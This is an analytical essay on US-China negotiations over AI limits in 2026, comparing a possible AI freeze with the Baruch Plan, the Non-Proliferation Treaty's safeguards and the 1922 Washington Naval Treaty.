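Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails". Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). By "guardrails" he may have meant something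 looser than regulation, but no text has been published that would confirm this.

Bessent described the most specific promise in a television interview the next day, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement in two ways, saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These are very different standards. If a general orders an attack and drones then choose their own targets, the attack meets the second but breaks the first.

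Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) notes that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side has explained how it would work. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published it.

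| Commitment | Evidence for it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | Written lists from both governments | Exchanging views on risks and benefits |
| Incident channel (September) | Written lists from both governments | Setting up a channel; no definition of an incident |
| Human control of AI (November) | Xi's remarks in the Chinese reports | Nothing specific |
| "Joint guardrails" (November) | Trump's remarks | Unknown |
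| People involved in military decisions (November) | Bessent's interview | Depends on which of his descriptions is right |

None of this caps chips, training runs or research. No inspector gained access to a data centre, and neither government named a penalty for breaking a promise. Washington tightened its chip controls that week, and neither government has described any change to them as made in exchange for restraint. A fourth meeting between Trump and Xi is due in Miami in mid-December.

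### The Chinese reply to Amodei

China's commerce ministry cited Amodei's September essay as proof of American ambitions for hegemony. Stan observes that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. That was odd, since the Pentagon had designated Amodei's company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. But the ministry was fairly accurate about where American policy was heading. Two months later, Washington restricted China's use of foreign data centres, one of the measures Amodei had asked for.

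Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, asked three researchers about the essay, including Xiao Qian. The other two objected to more than Anthropic's commercial interest. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology commentator, called the proposal groundless and hostile because Amodei wants to widen the American lead while saying that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people believe AI will settle national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure".

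Five researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already examined the Anthropic Institute's June report in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). They point out that Anthropic filed draft paperwork for its stock-market listing three days before the report and released two more powerful models five days after it. Many of the critics they quote are American, including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and Sam Altman, who accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing".

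The Fudan researchers' strongest point is about whom Anthropic's safety rules protect. The company refuses to let its models carry out mass surveillance of Americans or control fully autonomous weapons, but the surveillance rule doesn't protect foreigners, and neither rule restricts most foreign intelligence work. The researchers cite a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. A Chinese official who read this would have good reason to doubt that Anthropic's idea of safety includes the safety of China.

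The Fudan analysis also doubts that a pause is feasible. Besides the usual worries about verification, it notes that eight American technology firms agreed in May to put their AI on classified military networks, where outsiders can see very little. It adds that AI would pass through several generations while diplomats negotiated. These difficulties are serious. The analysis also argues that no pause could cover the thousands of start-ups and university labs working on AI, but this objection is weaker because hardly any of them have the tens of thousands of chips that a frontier training run needs.

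### The objection from permanent inferiority

The Chinese reaction implies a good argument, though nobody in Beijing has set it out formally. Amodei and many others want the United States to keep its lead and the chip controls, and to negotiate from there. If China agreed to slow down on those terms, it would stay behind permanently, whereas if it refused, it could still try to catch up. China therefore has no reason to negotiate on those terms.

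Whether this is right depends on how dangerous Beijing thinks the race is. In the payoff tables, losing the race costs a country 20 points and a catastrophe costs it 180. Suppose that a treaty fixing China in second place also costs Beijing 20. If both countries race on equal terms, the chances of winning and losing cancel out, so with a probability c of catastrophe Beijing expects

−180c.

The treaty is better for Beijing only if c is above 20/180, or about 11%.

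Pressure can lower that threshold. If chip controls cut China's chance of winning the race to 20%, Beijing expects −12 − 168c from racing, and the treaty becomes the better choice once c exceeds about 5%. Generosity can have nearly the same effect. If Washington improves the terms so that the treaty costs Beijing only 10 points, the threshold is below 6% without any chip controls. So the objection succeeds against harsh terms offered to a government that considers catastrophe unlikely, and it gets much weaker if either of those things changes. (All this assumes that Beijing expects Washington to keep its word.)

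The objection also fails if it is about talks rather than treaties, because China kept talking throughout 2026 while the controls got tighter. Beijing may learn something from talks or get the controls relaxed, and talking requires it to give up much less than a binding limit would.

### What China has proposed

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and the government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan gives the United Nations a central role and calls for open-source sharing, common safety standards and help for developing countries that want to build their own AI.

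China's plan differs from Amodei's coalition mainly in who can join. Countries would not have to reject AI-powered repression, which makes the plan easier for most governments to accept but much less attractive to anyone who shares Amodei's fears about autocracy. It would also suit China commercially, since Chinese companies release many of the best open models. Chinese diplomats can reasonably say that they have offered cooperation on AI safety, but they have not offered a freeze, because the plan does not limit frontier training.

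### Whether Beijing wants to slow down

Amodei thinks the Communist Party's political fears will slow Chinese AI a little, and there is a precedent for this. In late 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a huge financial technology company, and spent much of the next two years restraining other technology firms, which did considerable harm to the economy. Since 2023 China has also required companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values".

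But those AI rules govern what a model tells the public, and a company can comply while training more capable models. In January Amodei also feared that AI would make the party's rule permanent. Both predictions could be true, because AI would strengthen the party if the party could control it, and threaten the party otherwise. The party would then have a reason to slow AI development only to the extent that it doubted its control. It might just as easily respond to that doubt by putting the best models under closer state supervision and continuing to develop them.

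Other evidence is similarly ambiguous. Beijing's slow approval of H200 imports left China's AI companies with less computing power, but Bessent attributes the small number of orders to China's effort to build its own chips. In August 2025 the Chinese government set a target for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027. That shows great enthusiasm for using AI, but a freeze would still allow people to use existing models. A country that expects to win through adoption might give up less in a freeze than one that depends on having the best model.

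During the September visit, Xi told Trump that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", and in November he spoke of human control. He did not call for slower development in either remark. The Fudan researchers go further and write that "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities".

I think this is decent evidence that Beijing takes some AI risks seriously, but very little evidence that it wants to slow down alone. We can learn less from it about a mutual slowdown, because neither government has published anything indicating that the other proposed one.

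### Whether hostile language prevents a deal

Shultz and Tegmark both think treating China as the enemy makes cooperation less likely. The Chinese reaction to Amodei supports them to some extent, since the commerce ministry and the researchers in Global Times responded mostly to the chip controls and hardly at all to his warnings about losing control of AI. If he had published the two arguments separately, Beijing might have found the warnings harder to dismiss. Chow cites former American officials who say safety talks also serve American interests, because they give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses.

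CFR and other supporters of pressure usually reply that friendly dialogue has achieved little. The Geneva talks of 2024 led to no agreement on AI limits. Events in 2026 also count against the strongest version of the criticism. Beijing denounced Amodei's essay in mid-September and agreed to an AI dialogue less than two weeks later. Xi met Trump on the day new chip restrictions took effect. Bessent announced the military understanding in the same interview in which he said American labs had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

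However, nothing China agreed to in 2026 required it to give up much. Hostile language may do little harm to a hotline but a great deal to a treaty that requires inspections, because Beijing would have to trust Washington with its secrets and expect Washington to lift pressure later.

The Geneva talks are also poor evidence that pressure works, because Washington already had the chip controls as leverage but refused to trade them for anything. The November talks were similar, since Washington tightened the controls without publicly saying what China could do to get them loosened. Neither side of the dispute can point to a case in which the United States offered to loosen chip controls on China in return for limits on frontier AI.

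## Nuclear weapons: the Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States once offered to give up a technological lead in return for limits on everyone. In June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would scrap them and put its nuclear plants under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. In 1968 the nuclear powers tried a different bargain, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which they kept their weapons and most other countries promised not to build any. The treaty is still in force but has weakened.

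### An authority to own the dangerous plants

Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led a committee on what the United States should propose. A board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, advised the committee and mostly followed the ideas of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their study, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (March 1946), became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

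The consultants started from the fact that mining uranium, refining it and making fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction, involve much the same steps for a power station as for a bomb. A country could therefore do most of the work on a bomb legally and divert the material at the end. The consultants saw "no prospect for security" in a ban that relied on inspection alone, in a passage quoted on the website HistoryCentral.

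The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. Countries could still run safer facilities, such as research reactors. This would make inspection much easier, because any national plant for making fissile material would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also do its own research so that its staff could recognise misuse.

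Under the plan, a government might still seize a plant on its territory and might then have a bomb within a year. Other countries would have that much warning, or less if the government had prepared in secret.

### Control first, disarmament last

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, kept most of the consultants' scheme and put the steps in this order:

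1. Countries agree on a treaty, including punishments for breaking it.
2. The authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and takes control of them.
3. It takes over the dangerous plants in stages, until the whole system works.
4. The United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has and hands over the rest of its knowledge.

Baruch gave no dates for the stages of his plan. According to Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for Congress, the UN Atomic Energy Commission later proposed to decide for itself when each stage was complete. Most of the commission's 12 members sided with the United States.

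The Americans had a military reason to disarm last. By April 1946 their army had discharged nearly 7 million people, while the Soviet Union kept its large forces, so the bomb was now their main defence. Truman told Baruch not to "throw away our gun" until the United States was sure that nobody else could arm.

Baruch's main addition to the Acheson-Lilienthal plan was punishment for violators. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can each veto its decisions, but he wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy. He argued that a bomb could be used before a debate ended. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed sanctions as unworkable. Lilienthal's consultants expected a violation to lead to war in any case.

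### The Soviet answer

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and only then set up controls. The veto would stay. The Soviet government acknowledged that nothing guaranteed an agreement on controls would follow.

Each proposal asked the other side to give up its main protection first. The Baruch Plan would have sent foreign officials into the closed Soviet Union and ended its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would have given up its bombs with no guarantee that inspections would follow.

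Moscow made a small concession. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin approved a proposal in November 1946 for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But Soviet negotiators would accept only periodic inspections of declared sites, and offered almost nothing on secret ones. On 31 December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had little effect, because Moscow could veto the plan in the Security Council. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

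### Why the plan failed

The simplest explanation for the Baruch Plan's failure is that Stalin wanted a bomb and no terms would have stopped him. He had launched a crash programme in August 1945. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* says a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside". Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb. He added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either.

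Others blame the American terms. Wu finds that American officials worked hard to make the system effective but gave little thought to what Moscow could accept. The United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini less than a month after Baruch's speech. Its demand on the veto was also hard to defend, since it had insisted on a veto for itself when the UN was founded. Wu cites Bernhard Bechhoefer, who had worked on arms control at the State Department and thought the demand let Moscow oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", by arguing about voting rules instead of defending Soviet secrecy.

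American officials also misjudged their lead. They expected the Soviet Union to need 5 to 25 years to build a bomb, so they thought they had time to insist on their own terms.

The Soviet evidence favours the first explanation, and the veto was probably a minor obstacle. But the American terms gave Stalin little reason to reconsider. He could expect a bomb within a few years if he refused, while accepting meant stopping work early in the plan and waiting for a mostly pro-American commission to decide when the United States should disarm. Unless the plan took less than about three years to complete, he would reach equality sooner by refusing, even if the Americans kept every promise.

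The Baruch Plan's failure is discouraging for anyone who wants to bargain from a position of strength, because the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, the largest lead possible. It counts especially against Amodei's hope that a rival will eventually accept second place, since he expects his main source of leverage, like the American monopoly, to last only a few years. However, the United States attached no penalty to refusing the plan, so its failure is weak evidence against the threats that Simon Goldstein and Salib propose. MIRI's draft treaty avoids the dispute over the veto by giving one each to the United States and China, but its council therefore cannot punish either country.

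### The bargain of 1968

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. These are its main articles:

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to make them |
| II | Other parties may not make or acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | Those other parties accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material, and nobody may export such material or the equipment for it to them without inspection |
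| IV | Every party may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and parties share civil technology |
| VI | Every party must negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm |
| IX | A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 |
| X | A party may leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests |

The 1967 cut-off made five countries legal nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The other signatories got civil technology, a promise of disarmament and some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb, which may have mattered more. A country that does not much want a bomb, but fears being the only one in its region without one, has a good reason to sign if its neighbours also sign and accept inspection.

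The NPT was much easier for the nuclear powers to accept than the Baruch Plan because it set no date for their disarmament. It also required little inspection of them. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects only selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states, which can withdraw material from inspection. A freeze on AI would need strict inspection of the United States and China, and the NPT offers almost no experience of inspecting a superpower so strictly.

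In 1974 India, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they may sell and on what conditions. The United States, Russia and China all belong to it, so rivals cooperate to keep dangerous technology from others. Amodei's coalition would instead use export controls against one of the rivals, so the group is a better model for a later agreement in which Washington and Beijing both want to keep the most dangerous models away from terrorists.

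### How inspectors count plutonium

IAEA inspectors work rather like auditors. A country declares its nuclear material, and they count it, measure samples, seal containers and compare the results with the country's records. These checks are called safeguards. The agency plans them around a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, and the time it would take to turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA's glossary gives these values:

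| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

(Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. It makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and at least 20% of highly enriched uranium. The times assume that the country has already built and tested everything else it needs.)

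The shorter the time, the more often inspectors have to visit, and they also have to measure accurately. If a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year and inspectors can account for it only to within 1%, they can't be sure whether 8 kg is missing. Inspectors of data centres would have the same problem accounting for chip time.

Some experts think the agency's quantities are too high. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that a bomb can be made with less, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would need about twice as many inspections, which it would struggle to afford. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* refers to an earlier proposal to cut the quantities about eightfold, to 1 kg for plutonium and about 3 kg for highly enriched uranium.

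Careful accounting does not reveal material that a country never declares. Iraq belonged to the treaty and passed its inspections, but after the Gulf War of 1991 inspectors found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place close to buildings they had regularly visited.

The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional further agreement that requires countries to report more activities, including uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice and take dust samples, which may contain traces of secret work. In about 2021 the IAEA counted 136 countries with the protocol in force. These reforms came only after a discovery that followed a war. A freeze on AI might not last long enough for negotiators to learn that way, so inspectors would need to look for undeclared data centres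 from the start.

### Nine nuclear states instead of thirty

When governments proposed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, some people predicted 25 to 30 nuclear-armed countries within 20 years, according to doc.surf's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. More than half a century later there are nine: the five nuclear powers the treaty recognizes, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

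The Non-Proliferation Treaty is not the only reason that few countries have nuclear weapons. Bombs are expensive, and American allies such as Japan and West Germany could rely on American protection instead. Nobody knows how many countries would have built a bomb without the treaty. Still, its record is good for a treaty with weak enforcement. North Korea is the only country that has announced its withdrawal, though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

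North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but never fully complied. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty did not require it to return or dismantle anything when it left, so it could keep the plants it had built as a member. MIRI's draft tries to prevent this sort of breakout by making a country surrender its large clusters before it leaves. The treaty's three months' notice is also too short for some materials, since a country with enough highly enriched uranium metal might make the parts for a bomb in ten days.

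Iran is a harder case because it has not left the treaty. The IAEA's board found it in breach of its inspection agreement, and American officials say it enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose. The United States and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities that were under IAEA safeguards. Xinhua reported that the agency's board voted in September 2026 to refer Iran to the Security Council. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the agency in November it could not discuss new inspections while President Trump was threatening to attack, but would resume its obligations when conditions allowed.

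On 12 November Iran's Assembly of Experts, a senior clerical body, urged the authorities to consider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By 23 November members of parliament had registered bills to withdraw, the Russian magazine *Profile* reported, but parliament had not passed them.

Supporters of the strikes on Iran can argue that they destroyed facilities that a country in breach might have used to build a bomb, while Iran can argue that accepting inspectors did not protect it from attack. Both arguments matter for AI, because MIRI's treaty and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction rely, as a last resort, on the threat of destroying data centres. Strikes can delay a programme, but those on Iran also left inspectors knowing less about what remained, and they may persuade other countries that hiding facilities is safer than declaring them.

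### A promise without a date

Members of the NPT meet about every five years to review it. The conference of April and May 2026 ended without an agreed document, like the previous two, in 2015 and 2022. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the main obstacle was a paragraph saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the paragraph, and Iran rejected it.

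An older dispute about Article VI, the treaty's disarmament clause, underlay the disagreement. The five nuclear powers recognized by the treaty disagreed about much else but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the drafts. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists some of the deletions, including a statement that extending the treaty indefinitely did not mean keeping weapons indefinitely, and a reference to human control over nuclear weapons, the subject of the Biden-Xi agreement of 2024. The treaty's legal obligations remain in force, but Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, finds that countries support it much more strongly in words than in action.

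The countries without nuclear weapons have few ways to make the nuclear states keep their promise to pursue disarmament. The treaty originally required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so the countries without weapons lost their best source of leverage, the option of refusing an extension. Finke's five-year AI agreement would preserve that leverage.

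China is one of the legal nuclear powers, but its arsenal is much smaller than the American one. At the conference, a Chinese official called Washington's proposal for arms control talks among several powers an attempt to shift responsibility from the country with the largest arsenal, and said that China had no interest. Beijing may therefore resist an AI deal that imposes equal restraint on unequal parties, even if the terms look reasonable to Washington. It could also point out that countries which agreed in 1968 to forgo nuclear weapons are still waiting for the nuclear powers to disarm.

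### Chips and plutonium

Most proposals to verify an AI agreement treat advanced chips much as the NPT treats fissile material. The two have important things in common, but they differ in ways that mostly make AI harder to control:

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips |
| Amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium | 29,000 H100s for 100 days, for a run of 10^26 FLOP |
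| Event to detect | A test explosion | A training run |
| Who does the work | Mostly governments | Mostly companies |
| Civil value | Limited | Vast |
| Making another | Needs more fissile material | Needs a copy of a file |

The best argument for comparing frontier AI to nuclear weapons is that both have a bottleneck. A developer needs chips for a frontier model, much as a country needs fissile material for a bomb. The chip bottleneck is narrower, since many countries have uranium. Inspectors can also count chips one by one, while plutonium often passes through a plant as liquid or powder.

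Chips lose their importance faster, too. Plutonium from the 1940s would still be dangerous today. But Gordon Goldstein reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by more than 300% a year since 2022, which means it has at least quadrupled annually. At that rate, a hidden stock equal to 5% of the world's capacity would be less than 0.1% three years later. (A freeze that capped chip production would stop this dilution, so old hidden chips would matter for longer.)

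Better algorithms work in the opposite direction, cutting the compute needed for a given model threefold every year. The IAEA's 25 kg figure for uranium-235 has not changed since the agency's first glossary in 1980. If the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb had fallen as fast as compute, 8 kg would have become about 100 grams after four years, and the agency would have had to inspect hospitals and university laboratories.

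Nuclear tests are easier to detect than training runs. Sensors around the world can pick up the shock waves from a test, but a training run looks much like other work in a data centre. In one respect, training runs are a better target for inspectors, because stopping one partway through can prevent a dangerous model from being completed. A nuclear test happens only after a country has built a bomb, and a country can build one without testing it, as the United States did with the uranium bomb it dropped on Hiroshima.

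Private ownership makes AI harder to control but is probably not the main problem. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the American government ownership of fissile material, which Wu describes as an unprecedented intrusion into private business. Congress could do something similar with AI, or at least regulate companies much more strictly. But Congress passed the 1946 act before a civil nuclear industry existed, whereas AI companies already have large profits to defend and the money to lobby.

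A more serious difficulty is that civilian AI is valuable and hard to separate from the AI that a freeze would forbid. Article IV could offer nuclear technology as a reward for forgoing weapons because most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, which a country would have to enrich much further for a bomb. Inspectors can look for the enrichment plant it would have to build or misuse. With AI, the same chips that help a hospital can often train a forbidden model. Governments could share the use of supervised data centres instead of selling the chips. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed a similar arrangement, international ownership, because civilian and military nuclear work were also hard to separate. China might object to sharing data centres, as Stalin objected to international ownership.

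The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is weakest on copying. Someone who steals a bomb design still has to obtain plutonium. An AI model with a trillion parameters, the numbers set during training, takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, and a connection of ten gigabits per second could copy it in under 15 minutes. The thief would need chips to run the model, but far fewer than it took to train. Safeguards on chips can therefore help prevent someone from building a dangerous model, but they are much less effective once the model has been stolen or published.

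One difference between nuclear weapons and AI favours AI agreements. Stalin could be confident that having a bomb would make him stronger, because a bomb could not act against him on its own. Governments that feared losing control of superintelligence would have a reason to stop that neither side had in 1946. The nuclear record is therefore a better guide to how hard inspection would be than to whether the two governments will want a deal.

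### Limiting a weapon before anyone has it

*The Manhattan Project*, published by the Atomic Archive, recounts a warning that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who later advised Truman, gave in September 1944, before the bomb existed. They argued that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, and that only international agreements could provide security. Their estimate was much more accurate than that of officials who later expected the lead to last up to 25 years.

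An agreement made before any country had nuclear bombs would have avoided the dispute that wrecked the Baruch Plan, because no country would have had to disarm first. The NPT's record supports the same idea, since the treaty has been much better at stopping countries from building a first bomb than at getting rid of existing ones. None of the five nuclear powers recognized by the treaty has disarmed. South Africa is the only country that has built its own bombs and then dismantled them all.

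Few governments will accept foreign inspectors because of a weapon that may never work, and in 1944 nobody could show that an atomic bomb would. Hiroshima removed that doubt, but Stalin responded by speeding up his own programme, which suggests that seeing how dangerous a weapon is may also convince governments that they need one.

It is also hard to write rules for something nobody has built. The IAEA can use 8 kg as a threshold because physicists understand how bombs work, but nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. Amodei made a similar objection to a pause in 2023. Others want to begin anyway. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes an initiative to bring governments, AI companies and security experts together before today's choices limit what they can do later.

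AI today is at a stage comparable to that of nuclear weapons somewhere between 1944 and 1946. The United States already has a lead that would be disputed in negotiations, but neither it nor China has superintelligence, so a ban on building it would not require either country to destroy anything. That part of an agreement should be easier to negotiate now than after one of them has built it.

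## Limits agreed between rivals: warships in 1922 and missiles in 1987

In 1922 and again in 1987, rival powers agreed to destroy some of their own strongest weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships for nearly 15 years, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished a whole class of missiles for about 30. In 1921 and 1981, the Americans had offered to give up the weapons that gave them leverage as soon as their rivals gave up theirs, whereas the Baruch Plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until the end of the process.

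### Thirty ships offered in one speech

In August 1916 Congress authorised a navy as strong as any other country's. By 1921 the United States was building 15 capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers, the largest warships of the time). Britain had more ships, but the new American ones would soon outclass them, and Britain owed American lenders a huge war debt. Japan was aiming for a first-line fleet of 16 capital ships and spending as much as a third of its national budget on naval construction, according to Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*. Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, had admitted in 1919 that his country could not keep up with the United States.

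On 12 November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington with an offer to scrap warships, when most delegates expected only a speech of welcome. He proposed that the United States scrap all 15 of its unfinished ships and 15 old ones, and he named the ships that Britain and Japan should scrap. The Spectator (1921) put the total for the three countries at 66. The United States had already spent more than $330 million on its unfinished ships, according to Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), which prints his speech and proposal. Hughes based each country's share on the navy it already had, because he thought an argument about what each country needed would never end.

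His threat to build was weaker than it looked. Two senators had told Elihu Root, another American delegate, that Congress would not fund the Navy's plans. But President Harding thought a generous public offer would help even if it failed. John Maurer explains in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994) that Harding expected Congress to support a larger navy if Britain or Japan refused, which would have made the American threat more credible.

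The conference took less than three months. Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) prints the treaty, which set the capital ships of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5 to 5 to 3. France and Italy also signed and got 175,000 tons each. These are the limits on total tonnage for the three largest navies, in that order:

| Type of ship | Hughes's proposal | Treaty |
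|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 500,000; 500,000; 300,000 | 525,000; 525,000; 315,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 80,000; 80,000; 48,000 | 135,000; 135,000; 81,000 |
| Cruisers and destroyers | 450,000; 450,000; 270,000 | No limit |
| Submarines | 90,000; 90,000; 54,000 | No limit |

No country could start building a capital ship for ten years, with a few listed exceptions. After that, countries could build only replacements for old ships, none larger than 35,000 tons. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the halt to the end of 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

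### Reading Tokyo's cables

Japan's naval planners wanted 70% of American strength, the least they thought could stop an American fleet from crossing the Pacific and winning. Hughes insisted on 60%. Meanwhile, an American codebreaking unit, the Black Chamber, was reading Japan's diplomatic cables. On 28 November it intercepted instructions for the Japanese delegates to avoid a clash with the United States and Britain. If they could not get 70%, they could fall back to 65%, and then to 60% if Japan kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes wanted to scrap, and the powers limited their fortifications in the Pacific.

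An account by the U.S. Army concludes that knowing Japan's lowest acceptable ratio put the United States in a powerful negotiating position, but Markle thinks the cables mostly confirmed what Hughes already intended to do. Hughes had announced the 60% ratio before he saw them and never moved from it. The American ambassador in Tokyo was also telling him that the Japanese government would not support an extreme position.

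Markle is probably right about the ratio, but the cables may have helped Hughes more by showing how much Japan cared about American bases. Hughes agreed not to strengthen the fortifications of the Philippines and Guam. Japan valued this promise, and the United States gave up little by making it, since Congress was not going to pay for the work anyway. An American negotiator would likewise benefit from being able to offer China something it badly wants that the United States hardly needs.

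### What second place was worth to Japan

If the United States and Japan had still scrapped the same old ships but finished the new ones, the American fleet would have reached about 1.1 million tons and the Japanese fleet about 560,000, or half as much, based on the tonnages in the proposal and the treaty. The treaty gave Japan 60% of the American tonnage. Kato warned Tokyo that if the talks failed, a naval race would leave Japan with less than the 60% it was refusing.

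Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, and in exchange the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two. The limits on fortifications covered Hong Kong as well as the American islands, though not Hawaii or Singapore. Maurer concludes that these limits left Japan dominant in the western Pacific. The treaty also saved money. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Japan's prime minister, Takahashi, told parliament that the country could now reduce its military spending.

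Japan, a proud and ambitious country, accepted second place for more than a decade, which is some evidence that China might too. But a Japanese fleet 60% as strong as America's might still have won near Japan, because the American fleet would have had to cross an ocean without good bases. AI offers no obvious equivalent to that protection, because a better American model would be just as useful against China as at home. Beijing would need some other protection, such as limits on military uses of AI that it could check.

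### Why nobody needed inspectors

The naval powers promised to tell each other when they started and finished each new capital ship, and how large it was. They did not send inspectors, but a battleship took about three years to build in a large shipyard, where foreigners would almost certainly notice it. A country that wanted to leave the treaty had to give two years' notice, after which the treaty ended for everyone. Its rivals would therefore have time to start building before it had many new ships.

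A ship's weight was harder to check than its existence, and Japan and Italy built cruisers well over the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons. An AI agreement would have the same weakness, since counting chips is easier than monitoring how they are used. It would also need to give much faster warning of violations than the naval treaty did, because the data centres already exist.

### Rivalry moves to cruisers and aircraft

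Hughes had proposed limits on the total tonnage of smaller warships, but France refused to accept them. The treaty therefore limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but let countries build as many as they liked. Navies soon began building cruisers up to these limits. Japanese planners called them "semi-capital ships", and Japan also built large submarines to wear down an American fleet crossing the Pacific. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to limit cruisers, mainly because Britain and the United States could not agree. The London treaty did so in 1930.

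Hughes never proposed a limit on naval aircraft, because navies could easily adapt civilian ones. The treaty capped aircraft carriers, but it let each country convert two capital ships into carriers instead of scrapping them. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which were on Hughes's list for scrapping, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

Although the treaty shifted the race to cruisers, Maurer argues that this competition was much cheaper and less provocative than a battleship race would have been. However, aircraft carriers turned out to be more powerful than battleships, which few admirals expected in 1922.

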